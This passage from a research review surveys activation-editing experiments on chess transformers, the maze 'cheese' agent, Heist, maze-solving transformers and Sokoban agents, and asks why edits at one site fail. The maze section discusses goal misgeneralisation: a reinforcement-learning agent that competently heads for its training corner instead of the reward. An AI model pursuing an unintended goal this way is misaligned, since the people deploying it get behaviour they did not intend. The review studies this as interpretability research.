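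Karvonen's networks also estimate how strong the players are, and edits to this estimate support the explanation based on when the network uses the information. Probes for player strength were most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in games by weak players from the average in games by strong players, then added the difference to the last five layers of the large network. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the chess program Stockfish, on its lowest level, from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers, which would explain why a late edit can still change it. Because he edited five layers together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

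### Similar features at several layers

Chess networks can also repeat related information from layer to layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes three features for bishop moves in different layers. They are active in similar positions and carry information about the bishop to the squares it controls. If an experimenter deletes the bishop after the first of these features has acted, those squares may still encode that a bishop controls them. This could be another reason late edits fail, though the features' similarity doesn't show that any one of them could replace the others.

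### A challenge from probes at the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks using four training methods and six sets of games, including Karvonen's collection of Lichess games. They concluded that the board their probes decoded had no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

An opponent played White against each network and tried to make it produce an illegal move, with no editing of activations. In one version, the opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network used the board read by the probe to choose its moves, this should have caused more illegal moves than random play. It caused fewer in all 12 networks trained on random games. For the network trained on 10 million random games by ordinary next-token prediction, the attack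 succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves.

But Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes after the last layer, where the network has already computed its move. In Karvonen's small network, deleting a piece at that layer had almost no effect on the legal-move rate, while the same edit three layers earlier brought the rate to 85.5%. The attack may therefore show only that the network no longer uses the board by its last layer. To challenge the results from the middle layers, Balogh and Jelasity would need to probe those layers or edit the activations directly.

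## The maze agent: eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues set a single activation to a high value in one of the maze agent's eleven cheese-tracking channels, and the agent, a mouse, often walked towards the place that activation marked. Editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better than either edit.

### A goal learned in one corner

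Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze. Reaching the cheese earns it a reward and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current picture alone.

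When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes, heads for the top-right corner in others, and occasionally does neither. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and still walked on to the corner. Even in training, heading for the corner was not enough, because the mouse still had to find the cheese within the block.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start together and split at a fork, which the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training block. They then fitted a logistic regression that used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

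| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without this distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three distances, the model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese. Because the choice between cheese and corner is partly predictable from the maze, Mini and colleagues described the agent as having several goals that different situations activate.

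All three coefficients are negative, so greater distances make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one example, the mouse detoured four squares for cheese, while in another it ignored cheese only two squares off its route because that cheese was farther from the corner.

The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising, because an agent trying only to reach the reward quickly would count steps. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. But the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping either one lowers the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the researchers fitted the model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, including this one, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero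 or positive in four of them.

This behaviour complicates every attempt to retarget the mouse. An edit could affect the rest of the network just as cheese in the bottom-right corner would, and the mouse might still go to the top right, as it often does when the cheese really is in the bottom right. A fair test therefore compares the mouse's behaviour under the edit with its behaviour when the real cheese is at the target.

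### Picking out the channels

The researchers began by comparing two runs on the same maze, one with cheese and one without. Among the channels that differed, they noticed channel 55, which had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it.

They then set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese, and its behaviour otherwise stayed the same. The small effect is consistent with other channels holding the same information.

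To find those channels, the researchers moved the cheese around in a maze editor and watched all 128 channels. They chose the eleven that visibly followed it: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They judged this by eye, without a numerical threshold, so they would have missed any channel that encodes the cheese's location in a less obvious pattern.

The eleven channels do not all affect the mouse in the same way. In Mini and colleagues' original report, posted in March 2023, a high value in channel 88 steered the mouse much as one in channel 55 did, but a high value in channel 42 affected it only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers suspected that each channel makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the channels all encode the cheese's location, but later layers use that information differently depending on which channel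 it comes from.

### Swapping channels between mazes

If the eleven channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, a form of activation patching.

1. Run the network on another maze, B, and record the 2,816 values in the eleven channels.
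2. Run the network on maze A and pause at the same layer.
3. Overwrite the eleven channels with the values from B, leaving the other 117 channels alone.
4. Finish the run and compare the mouse's most likely action at A's decision square with its action before the edit.

Over 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in A and B, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The walls of A and B differed in both conditions, so most of the gap must come from the cheese's location.

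Even a successful edit could leave the action unchanged in the other 60% of cases. The new location may lie along the same branch as the old one, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore real cheese there. The 117 unedited channels also keep whatever information they have about the old location. To measure how much of the effect the eleven channels account for, the researchers would need to count how often the action changes when they move the real cheese to the same places.

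The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information about the maze. But some of these changes could be trivial, since a small disturbance can reverse the order of two almost equally likely actions.

In a second test, the researchers measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated the measurement with eleven randomly chosen channels from the rest of the layer.

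| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, where a random location increased the change in behaviour by about 43%. But even when the cheese stayed in the same place, replacing these channels changed behaviour more than replacing the random ones, which should not happen if the cheese-tracking channels encode only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the results were weaker than their hypothesis predicted, and suggested that they had picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general.

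The averages are small partly because they include every open square. Along most of a corridor the mouse can only go on or turn back, so the cheese's location has little effect on its choice. The count at decision squares is therefore more informative, although it has no control using random channels.

The swaps also reproduced the mouse's preference for cheese near the top right corner. When the values came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse usually went to where that cheese had been, but when they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it mostly went to the top right.

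### Scoring a route

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed to measure how strongly an edit draws the mouse to a chosen square. They took the shortest route from the start to that square and multiplied together the probabilities the network gives to each correct step. Long routes would always score badly on this measure, so they then took the nth root, where n is the number of steps:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

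P is the normalized path probability. Suppose a target is three steps away and the network gives the correct steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance of walking straight there. The target's score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2 for every target.

Scores for near and far squares are comparable, but a small difference in score can mean a large difference in the chance of an error-free walk. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of taking each step of a 20-step route correctly, it would complete the route without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. The mouse could still arrive more often, because these figures exclude walks in which it pauses or takes a wrong turn and comes back.

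### One channel, seven channels and eleven

The researchers first removed the cheese from each maze to make the results less variable. Then, for each open square, they edited the activations at the matching location in the 16×16 grids and computed that square's score. The scores in the table are averages over all open squares in 13×13 mazes.

| Condition | Edit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | Shown only as a heatmap |
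| Channel 55 | One activation set to +5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven "effective" channels | One activation in each set to +2.3 | Between the scores for one and eleven channels |
| All eleven channels | One activation in each set to +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese on the target square | None | Higher still, shown only as a heatmap |

Editing eleven channels instead of one raised the score by only 0.048, or about 7%. By changing a single number out of 32,768, the researchers achieved most of the score they got from editing all the channels they had identified.

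They didn't report an average for the unedited network, so the table can't show how much of the 0.647 comes from the edit. Some of it certainly doesn't, because even without an edit or cheese, the mouse tends to walk from the bottom left to the top right, so squares along that route already have high scores. The best available comparison of edited and unedited scores uses the seven effective channels (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113). Editing them raised the score at every distance from the usual route, by a factor of up to about five. Such ratios can be large just because the unedited score is close to zero.

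These mazes contained no cheese, so the other ten channels did not mark a rival location when the researchers edited channel 55. The test therefore measures insertion. Setting one activation in channel 55 high attracted the mouse, while setting the whole channel to zero only slightly reduced its pursuit of real cheese. Together, these results fit an OR gate, but they would also fit a network that adds up the signals from the channels.

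When the real cheese is still in the maze, an edit to one channel competes with the other ten, which still mark the true location. Mini and colleagues show examples in which the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the edited location, and others in which the edit failed. They did not compute average scores for this harder test, so the small advantage of editing eleven channels instead of one might be larger there.

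The edits also differ in total strength, since setting eleven activations to +1.0 adds up to 11, twice the +5.5 used for the single channel. The researchers tuned the strength separately for one channel and for eleven, which makes it less likely that the eleven-channel edit worked better only because it was stronger. But they chose the +5.5 by hand on a single maze, and a value that suited more mazes might have reduced the gap.

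### Where the missing effect must lie

Moving the real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven channels. The network's structure limits where the cheese information missing from those channels can be.

All information about the cheese passes through the layer that holds the eleven channels, so moving the cheese can influence the next action only by changing activations there. Any part of that influence that the eleven-channel edit misses must therefore be in the same layer. It could be in the other 117 channels, which may encode the cheese's location less visibly, or in the eleven channels themselves. The edit sets one activation in each of the eleven to +1.0, whereas real cheese can raise several neighbouring activations, by different amounts in different channels.

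The 16×16 grids also don't line up with the maze's 25×25 squares, so each activation covers about 2.4 squares on average. A target in one corridor may share an activation with a square on the other side of a wall, and the edit can't single out the target.

Mini and colleagues replaced all the values in channel 55 with a flat negative background and a single peak at the target. The mouse responded much as it had when they changed only one activation, so the details of the negative values do not seem to matter much. The mouse was also slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the flat background had erased channel 55's record of it. The researchers judged these effects by eye and tested only one channel.

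A more direct test would copy the eleven channels from a run on the same maze with the cheese at the target, leave the other 117 unchanged, and compute the same score. If the score matched the one for real cheese, the artificial shape of the edits would explain the gap. If it were lower, other channels would have to encode the location too. The resampling test also used realistic patterns, but they came from different mazes, and the researchers did not score whole routes.

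### Far from the usual route

The edits worked best on squares near the route the mouse normally takes to the top-right corner. Editing the seven effective channels gave an average score of about 0.9 on this route and less than 0.3 on squares 25 steps away. Beyond that, the score levelled off at around 0.2, no better than random steps. The unedited mouse scored even lower on those squares because it tends to walk away from them.

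In the discussion of the original report, one of the researchers roughly estimated that editing about eleven activations would steer the mouse to the top left corner with 50% success and to the bottom right with 14%. These figures were guesses from experience, not counts.

When the mouse fails to reach a target at the bottom right, the edit may not have conveyed the new location, or it may have conveyed it and the mouse went to the top right anyway, as it often does when real cheese is far from that corner. Scores for real cheese at the same distance would distinguish these explanations. Mini and colleagues' heatmaps show higher scores for real cheese than for the edits, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the edits rather than the mouse's preferences.

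Over 100 mazes, the average retargeting score fell as the mazes grew, whether the researchers used one, seven or eleven channels. Larger mazes contain more squares far from the mouse's usual route. From a handful of examples, the researchers had first thought that larger mazes made the mouse easier to retarget.

### Subtracting the cheese

To erase the cheese instead of moving it, Mini and colleagues edited every activation in the layer. They ran the network twice on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese and once without, and took the difference:

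cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted the same vector at every step of the mouse's walk. At the starting square, this must remove the cheese's effect on the network's output, because it leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese and every path from input to output passes through this layer. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the vector no longer exactly matches the cheese's effect on them.

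In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In some mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese had been hidden from the picture, but in others it did not. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the network.

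Zeroing channel 55 had a slight effect, while removing the cheese from every channel at once often made the mouse ignore it. This difference is the clearest sign of redundancy in this network. The researchers did not score the two edits on the same scale, but the difference is large enough to see in individual mazes.

The vector from one maze also worked in another maze with different walls, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector mostly encodes a location.

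Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. Grietzer, one of the researchers, proposed that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. On this account, subtracting it hides the cheese, but adding it only repeats information the network already has. Since the mouse ignores cheese in many mazes even when the channels mark it clearly, a stronger signal would not necessarily change its choice.

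### Adding the corner

In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner made a second vector for the top-right corner. He altered a maze's walls so that the mouse could reach a square closer to the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. The mouse was already known to head for the corner more often when such a path existed.

Adding this vector in the original maze attracted the mouse to the top right, but subtracting it had little effect. The cheese vector showed the opposite asymmetry. A reader suggested a similar explanation, that adding the vector creates the appearance of a path to the corner, while subtracting it does little because there is no such path to remove.

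On this account, both asymmetries arise because edits worked only when they changed the network's representation of the maze, by hiding visible cheese or adding a missing path. Edits that repeated a fact or removed one that was already absent did nothing.

Another reader objected that the layer might instead encode a general attraction to the corner, which the network computes from the available paths. Subtracting the vector should then weaken the attraction in any maze. The absence of this effect counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the next layers apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Once subtraction has pushed a value below zero, pushing it lower doesn't change the ReLU's output.

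Turner also found an exception. In the network trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 block, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in a maze where it had no such effect on the 5×5 network. The explanation based on repeated information would have to allow that the 6×6 network sometimes responds to a stronger signal.

Subtracting the cheese vector worked in nearly all of the 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The exceptions were the network trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the 2×2 network, which rarely does and gave ambiguous results. Turner judged these cases from the mouse's preferred moves in example mazes.

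When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. The mouse still moved fairly sensibly when he multiplied the top-right vector by as much as ten, but much larger multiples made its actions meaningless.

Turner tried subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and recalled that only this one gave interesting results. At any complete cut, the subtraction must work while the mouse is on its starting square. The failures at other complete cuts must therefore have come after the mouse moved, when the fixed vector no longer matched what the layer contained. So a failed subtraction at another layer does not show that the layer lacks information about the cheese.

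### From a location to a direction

The network has to use the cheese's location to choose its next step. In July 2023, a researcher returned to the network, examined its last convolutional layer, and found channels that represent directions.

To find these channels, the researcher made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed strongly between the two mazes, and its values had a high sum when the way to the cheese was up. This pattern held in other mazes. Channel 73 behaved the same way for moves to the right, and several other channels in the layer seemed to represent other directions or two directions at once.

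The direction channels also show how the corner competes with the cheese, because the same channel produced the same step toward either goal. The researcher chose positions at decision squares where the total for channel 73 was above 30. With cheese in the training block, the mouse went right in 98% of these positions, and right was the way to the cheese. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but right was the way to the cheese in only 33% of positions. In another 65%, it was the way to the top-right corner.

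To check that these channels influence the mouse, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards is usually unhelpful. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. Zeroing this one channel had a clear effect even though at least one other channel in the layer also seemed to represent "up".

An edit this late has a different effect from an edit to the cheese channels. Moving the peak in channel 55 changes the goal location that later layers receive, and they can still compute a route to it around the walls. Zeroing channel 121 only weakens the mouse's tendency to move in one direction, whichever goal produced it. Zeroing the 16 channels that had differed most between the two original mazes changed the mouse's preferences in many squares of the example maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

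### Agents with several targets

The cheese agent has only one object to find. Other researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on Heist, a game in which a mouse collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then reaches a gem. They expected each object to have its own channels, as Mini and colleagues had found for cheese.

The network used the same channels for all four objects. The researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the average value of each channel as the mouse walked towards it. The four curves rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 in the third convolutional layer and 0.93 in the fourth, but the level of activity in a channel depended on which object was the target.

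The researchers built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the mouse could go to any object first. Before they changed the network, the mouse went to the blue key 93% of the time. They then added the same number to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer.

| Number added to every activation | Object the mouse usually chose first | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
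| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

The edit changed every channel and location in the layer, so no unedited copy remained in that layer. But it did not encode a specific new fact, and the researchers could not predict which number would lead to which object. In the second convolutional layer, a change of only +0.3 sent the mouse to the red key in 75% of trials. Steering it to the gem worked best in the first layer, with a success rate of 50%, compared with 3% in the fourth.

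The researchers traced the effect to negative values that mark places the mouse still has to visit. As the mouse collects each object, the values around it rise towards zero. Adding a positive number to the whole layer makes it resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone, which would explain why the mouse goes for the green one. They had no good explanation for the effect of adding a negative number.

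They tested this account by setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero and leaving the fourth arm unchanged. The mouse went to the fourth arm every time, although the walls and objects were the same. Zero is well within the normal range of these activations, so this edit is more realistic than most edits that set a single activation very high. Those edits often needed values above 99.9% of naturally occurring activations.

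The researchers removed channels from the edit one at a time and found a set of 13 out of 32 that was enough to keep the mouse out of an arm every time, whichever object was in it. Leaving out a single channel from this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Each remaining channel matters partly because the researchers had already discarded the ones the edit could do without.

In the cheese agent, by contrast, one channel produced most of the effect of all eleven. The number of targets might explain the difference, because a network that must distinguish four objects may need to combine several channels to identify one. But the Heist network also has a third as many convolutional layers, and the researchers trained it on an unlimited supply of levels. Most of their results come from a single point in its training, and the channels involved changed somewhat as training continued.

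## Maze-solving transformers and a Sokoban agent

In transformers that receive a maze as text, researchers could often open a passage that wasn't there by switching on one feature, but they had less success removing a real one. In an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, several channels represent each direction of the planned route, but they are not simply interchangeable. Researchers steered this agent through whole levels by repeating edits to a single layer at every step.

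### A maze written as text

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers to solve mazes without a picture. The input is a list of connections in random order, each consisting of two neighbouring cells with an arrow between them and a semicolon at the end:

(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;

The start and target cells follow, and the network then writes the route one cell at a time. Two connections that meet in the maze can be far apart in the text, so the network has to join them itself.

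The best of these networks wrote exactly the right route in 82.4% of 6×6 mazes without loops. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes at a single token position, the marker that opens the route, to predict whether there was a wall on each side of each cell. The probes could reconstruct the maze from that position, most accurately at layer 2. The network had therefore gathered the connections there early on, while the original list remained at the positions before it. But the researchers didn't edit either copy, so their results don't show which one the network used.

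Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did make edits in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer transformers, called Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. The networks differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens.

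In both networks, first-layer attention heads copy information about the two cells of a connection to the semicolon that follows them. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this.

One of Stan's heads mostly attends to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a second mostly attends to cells where the sum is odd. Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so these two heads supply different ends of each connection. The third head splits its attention between the two ends and sometimes takes over from the "odd" head, so there is some overlap.

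Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer to find a direction for each connection. A single feature marked each connection in Terry, while in Stan there were two, one for the particular connection and one active for connections in general.

Earlier attempts to edit mazes along linear probe directions failed. Spies and colleagues suggest that in networks like Stan, such an edit also disturbs the general feature. If so, the edits failed because the direction was wrong, which explains the failure without a second copy.

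### Switching a connection on and off

Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed for it in a small sample, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made both edits after the first layer, at every semicolon, and checked whether the network's route fitted the altered maze. Additions tended to work better than removals over 200 examples for each connection.

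The evidence for this difference comes from only one of the networks, Stan. Adding connections worked in 35% of cases and removing them always failed, but the removals were not a fair test. They started from mazes with an extra connection, which made the input longer than Stan could handle, so Stan failed on these mazes even without the edit. Terry could handle longer inputs, but the paper gives its success rates only in a chart.

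Spare copies could explain the difference in Terry if they work like an OR gate, where one copy is enough. The edit doesn't change the token positions that hold the two cells' names, so attention in any of the five later layers could combine the names again. Spies and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

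The additions were also much larger edits than the removals. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, each with its own semicolon token. A missing connection has no semicolon, so to add one, the researchers switched its feature on at all 24. Removing a connection effectively changed only one position, because its feature was almost always already zero at the other 23 semicolons.

Additions mostly worked less well when the researchers set every feature to 10 instead of its own highest observed value. For one example connection, that value was 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so a setting of 10 would be about twice the maximum in Terry but below it in Stan.

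An experimenter could separate these explanations by switching a feature on at a single semicolon, which would match the size of the removal. The experimenter could also overwrite the two cell names at their own positions during removals. If removals then succeeded, those names had been acting as a spare copy. Adding information isn't always easier than removing it, since the maze agent's cheese vector worked when subtracted but not when added.

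### Path channels in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) studies a convolutional network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It solves 99.3% of the standard levels and 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set.

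The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels, numbered from 0. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Many of the channels store the agent's plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square at some point. These channels therefore encode future moves rather than part of the current state, such as the colour of an Othello disc. At every step, the network receives an image that shows the current positions of the boxes and targets.

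Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 20 that represent box movements. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

| Direction of push | Short-term channels | Long-term channels | Channels in layers 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Down | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Left | 4 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Right | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

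Another 10 channels track the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions, bringing the total to 59 path channels. Of the remaining 37 channels, eight encode the next move, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The researchers also ran an automatic search for such channels in four more separately trained networks and found between 21 and 28 box channels in each, so having several channels per direction is not an accident of one training run. The counts are approximate, because the automatic search found 31 box channels in the original network and manual inspection had found 20.

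The network builds its plan with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that compute the value at each location from its neighbours. Some kernels use the picture to start short paths at boxes and targets. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the paths meet. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so paths turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked. At walls, the network adds negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two short-term directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

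Speed is one of the two reasons Taufeeque and colleagues give for having several channels per direction. A kernel moves information only one square at a time, so using channels in successive layers lets a path grow by several squares before the next move.

The second reason is that two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one must cross it moving right, and the other must cross it later moving down. A short-term channel represents the push right, while a long-term channel represents the push down. After the first push, the short-term "right" channel becomes inactive and stops suppressing the short-term "down" channel, which then takes over the information from the long-term "down" channel.

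If erasing "right" on that square made "down" appear there, the network would have brought forward a different fact that it was already storing for later. An experimenter could mistake that fact for a backup of the erased one.

### Editing some of the channels or all of them

To test what the channels remember, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's stored value to zero and had the network recompute it from the previous picture and the other channels. This erased what the channel had built up over earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels and 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels.

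Resetting 37 of the 59 channels caused 72% of the damage of resetting all 59. The damage should have been small if one surviving channel per direction were enough, because a random draw of 37 would include all six channels for pushing right only about 5% of the time. The path channels therefore aren't interchangeable copies, which fits the explanation that they cover different distances and times. Measuring how much they overlap would require resetting the channels for one direction one by one.

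They also edited groups of channels to change the agent's next action. The table gives the success rates over 10,000 moves, with edits along linear probe directions for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Channels in the group | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, repeated across the whole grid | 4 | 99.7 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Box and agent paths | 30 | 88.1 |
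| Box paths | 20 | 86.3 |
| Agent paths | 10 | 53.2 |
| Probe direction for box movement | – | 82.5 |
| Probe direction for agent movement | – | 20.7 |

The channels for the next move are among the 37 whose stored values could be removed with little damage, because the network recomputes these channels before every move. Yet editing four of the next-move channels controlled the agent almost perfectly.

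Editing the agent channels as well as the box channels raised the success rate by only 1.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues say the agent channels alone scored low because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves with and without a push.

The experiment gives no results for editing a single path channel, so we don't know whether editing one would be nearly enough, as it was for the maze agent. Coordinated edits also take more care in this network because some channels mark a path with negative values, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the picture. Raising every channel at the same location would therefore produce conflicting signals about the path.

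### Editing one layer at every step

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already edited plans in another agent with the same architecture. For each square, one of their linear probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes worked about equally well at all three layers.

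For the edits, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the "never" vector at each square of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They edited one layer at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. Layers in the table are numbered from 1.

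| Layer | Walking route (%) | Walking route, control (%) | Box route (%) | Box route, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Editing any single layer was usually enough to change the walking route, even though the other two layers also held the plan. Edits to the box route worked better in later layers, likely in part because the last layer's output determines the move and also feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. The control results varied widely between random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the smallest gap, for box routes at layer 1, is the least certain.

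Bush and colleagues made these edits at one layer, repeating the "never" part at every step of the level and the direction part until the agent or box had moved as intended. They don't report a comparison with edits at several layers, or with an edit made only once. The results therefore show that a repeated edit at one layer can override the unedited layers, but not how much a coordinated edit across layers would add.

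As in the chess networks, the right strength for an edit depended on its size. Extending the direction edit to more squares of the long route helped when the edit was weak and hurt when it was strong. Leaving out the "never" part lowered the success rate, especially for walking routes.

The effect of editing a layer also depends on the level. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. Without extra time to compute before moving, the agent solved none of them. Editing its planned path at layer 2 often led it to a solution, but editing the box's direction there did no better than the control. Box edits at the same layer had succeeded in 72.7% of the two-route levels, but those edits had also marked the short route as "never", which may explain part of the difference.

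### How the next step overwrites an edit

In a recurrent network, an edit has to survive later ticks as well as later layers. Each layer of the Sokoban agent has two kinds of memory, a cell state c and a hidden state h, which contains the path channels. At every tick, the layer computes new values for both:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × j

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

At each tick, the layer recalculates i, j, f and o, which are grids of numbers, from the current picture, the hidden state of the layer before it and its own old hidden state. If an experimenter changes the path channels in the middle layer once, just after a move, the edit enters the next tick's calculation only through that layer's old hidden state. The picture is unchanged, and the layer before the edited one still holds the original plan. The network recomputes every layer three times before the agent moves again.

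Replacing the hidden and cell states of all three layers would remove everything the network had stored about earlier steps, but the next input image would again show every wall, box and target. An edit that puts a box in the wrong place would therefore probably have to be repeated for as long as the real box appears in the input.

The network also updates its plan when its input changes. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the agent formed a new route after walls appeared or disappeared during a level. The same process could remove an edited path that doesn't fit the map. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after an ordinary move, the new positions of the agent and boxes produce values of the opposite sign in the path channels, which erases the step the agent has just completed.

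How long an edit lasts may also depend on which memory it changes. Bush and colleagues edited the cell state. In the network Taufeeque and colleagues studied, replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by only 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. A single change to that network's cell state between moves would therefore probably have little effect. The agent Bush and colleagues edited came from a separate training run, so it may rely more on its cell state.

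Researchers can also stop the network from erasing a path. In one level, the agent extended a path into a wall, where negative values would normally have erased it. Taufeeque and colleagues made those values positive, and the network kept a plan that ran through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, at places where a plan had faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to competition between directions, which also weakens paths in the short-term channels.

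Neither group measured how quickly a one-time edit fades, but one example shows that it can last. Before the first move, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the hidden state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both, and the longer route won because it reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one stopped two squares short, the shorter one won. Both routes were possible on the real map, so the images the network received afterward did not conflict with either of them.

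## Why an edit at one site fails: the rival explanations

When an edit at one site fails, the network may have recovered the old fact from somewhere else, or the edit may not have changed the fact properly. At least five explanations fit the failures in Othello, chess and maze networks. Researchers have rarely been able to choose between them because most experiments record only whether the final move changed. But the explanations predict different activity in the later layers and different further changes that would make the edit work.

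### Five explanations and what they predict

Suppose an experimenter edits an eight-layer Othello network's activations after layer 4, at the last token position, to change a white disc to black, but the network still predicts moves as if the disc were white.

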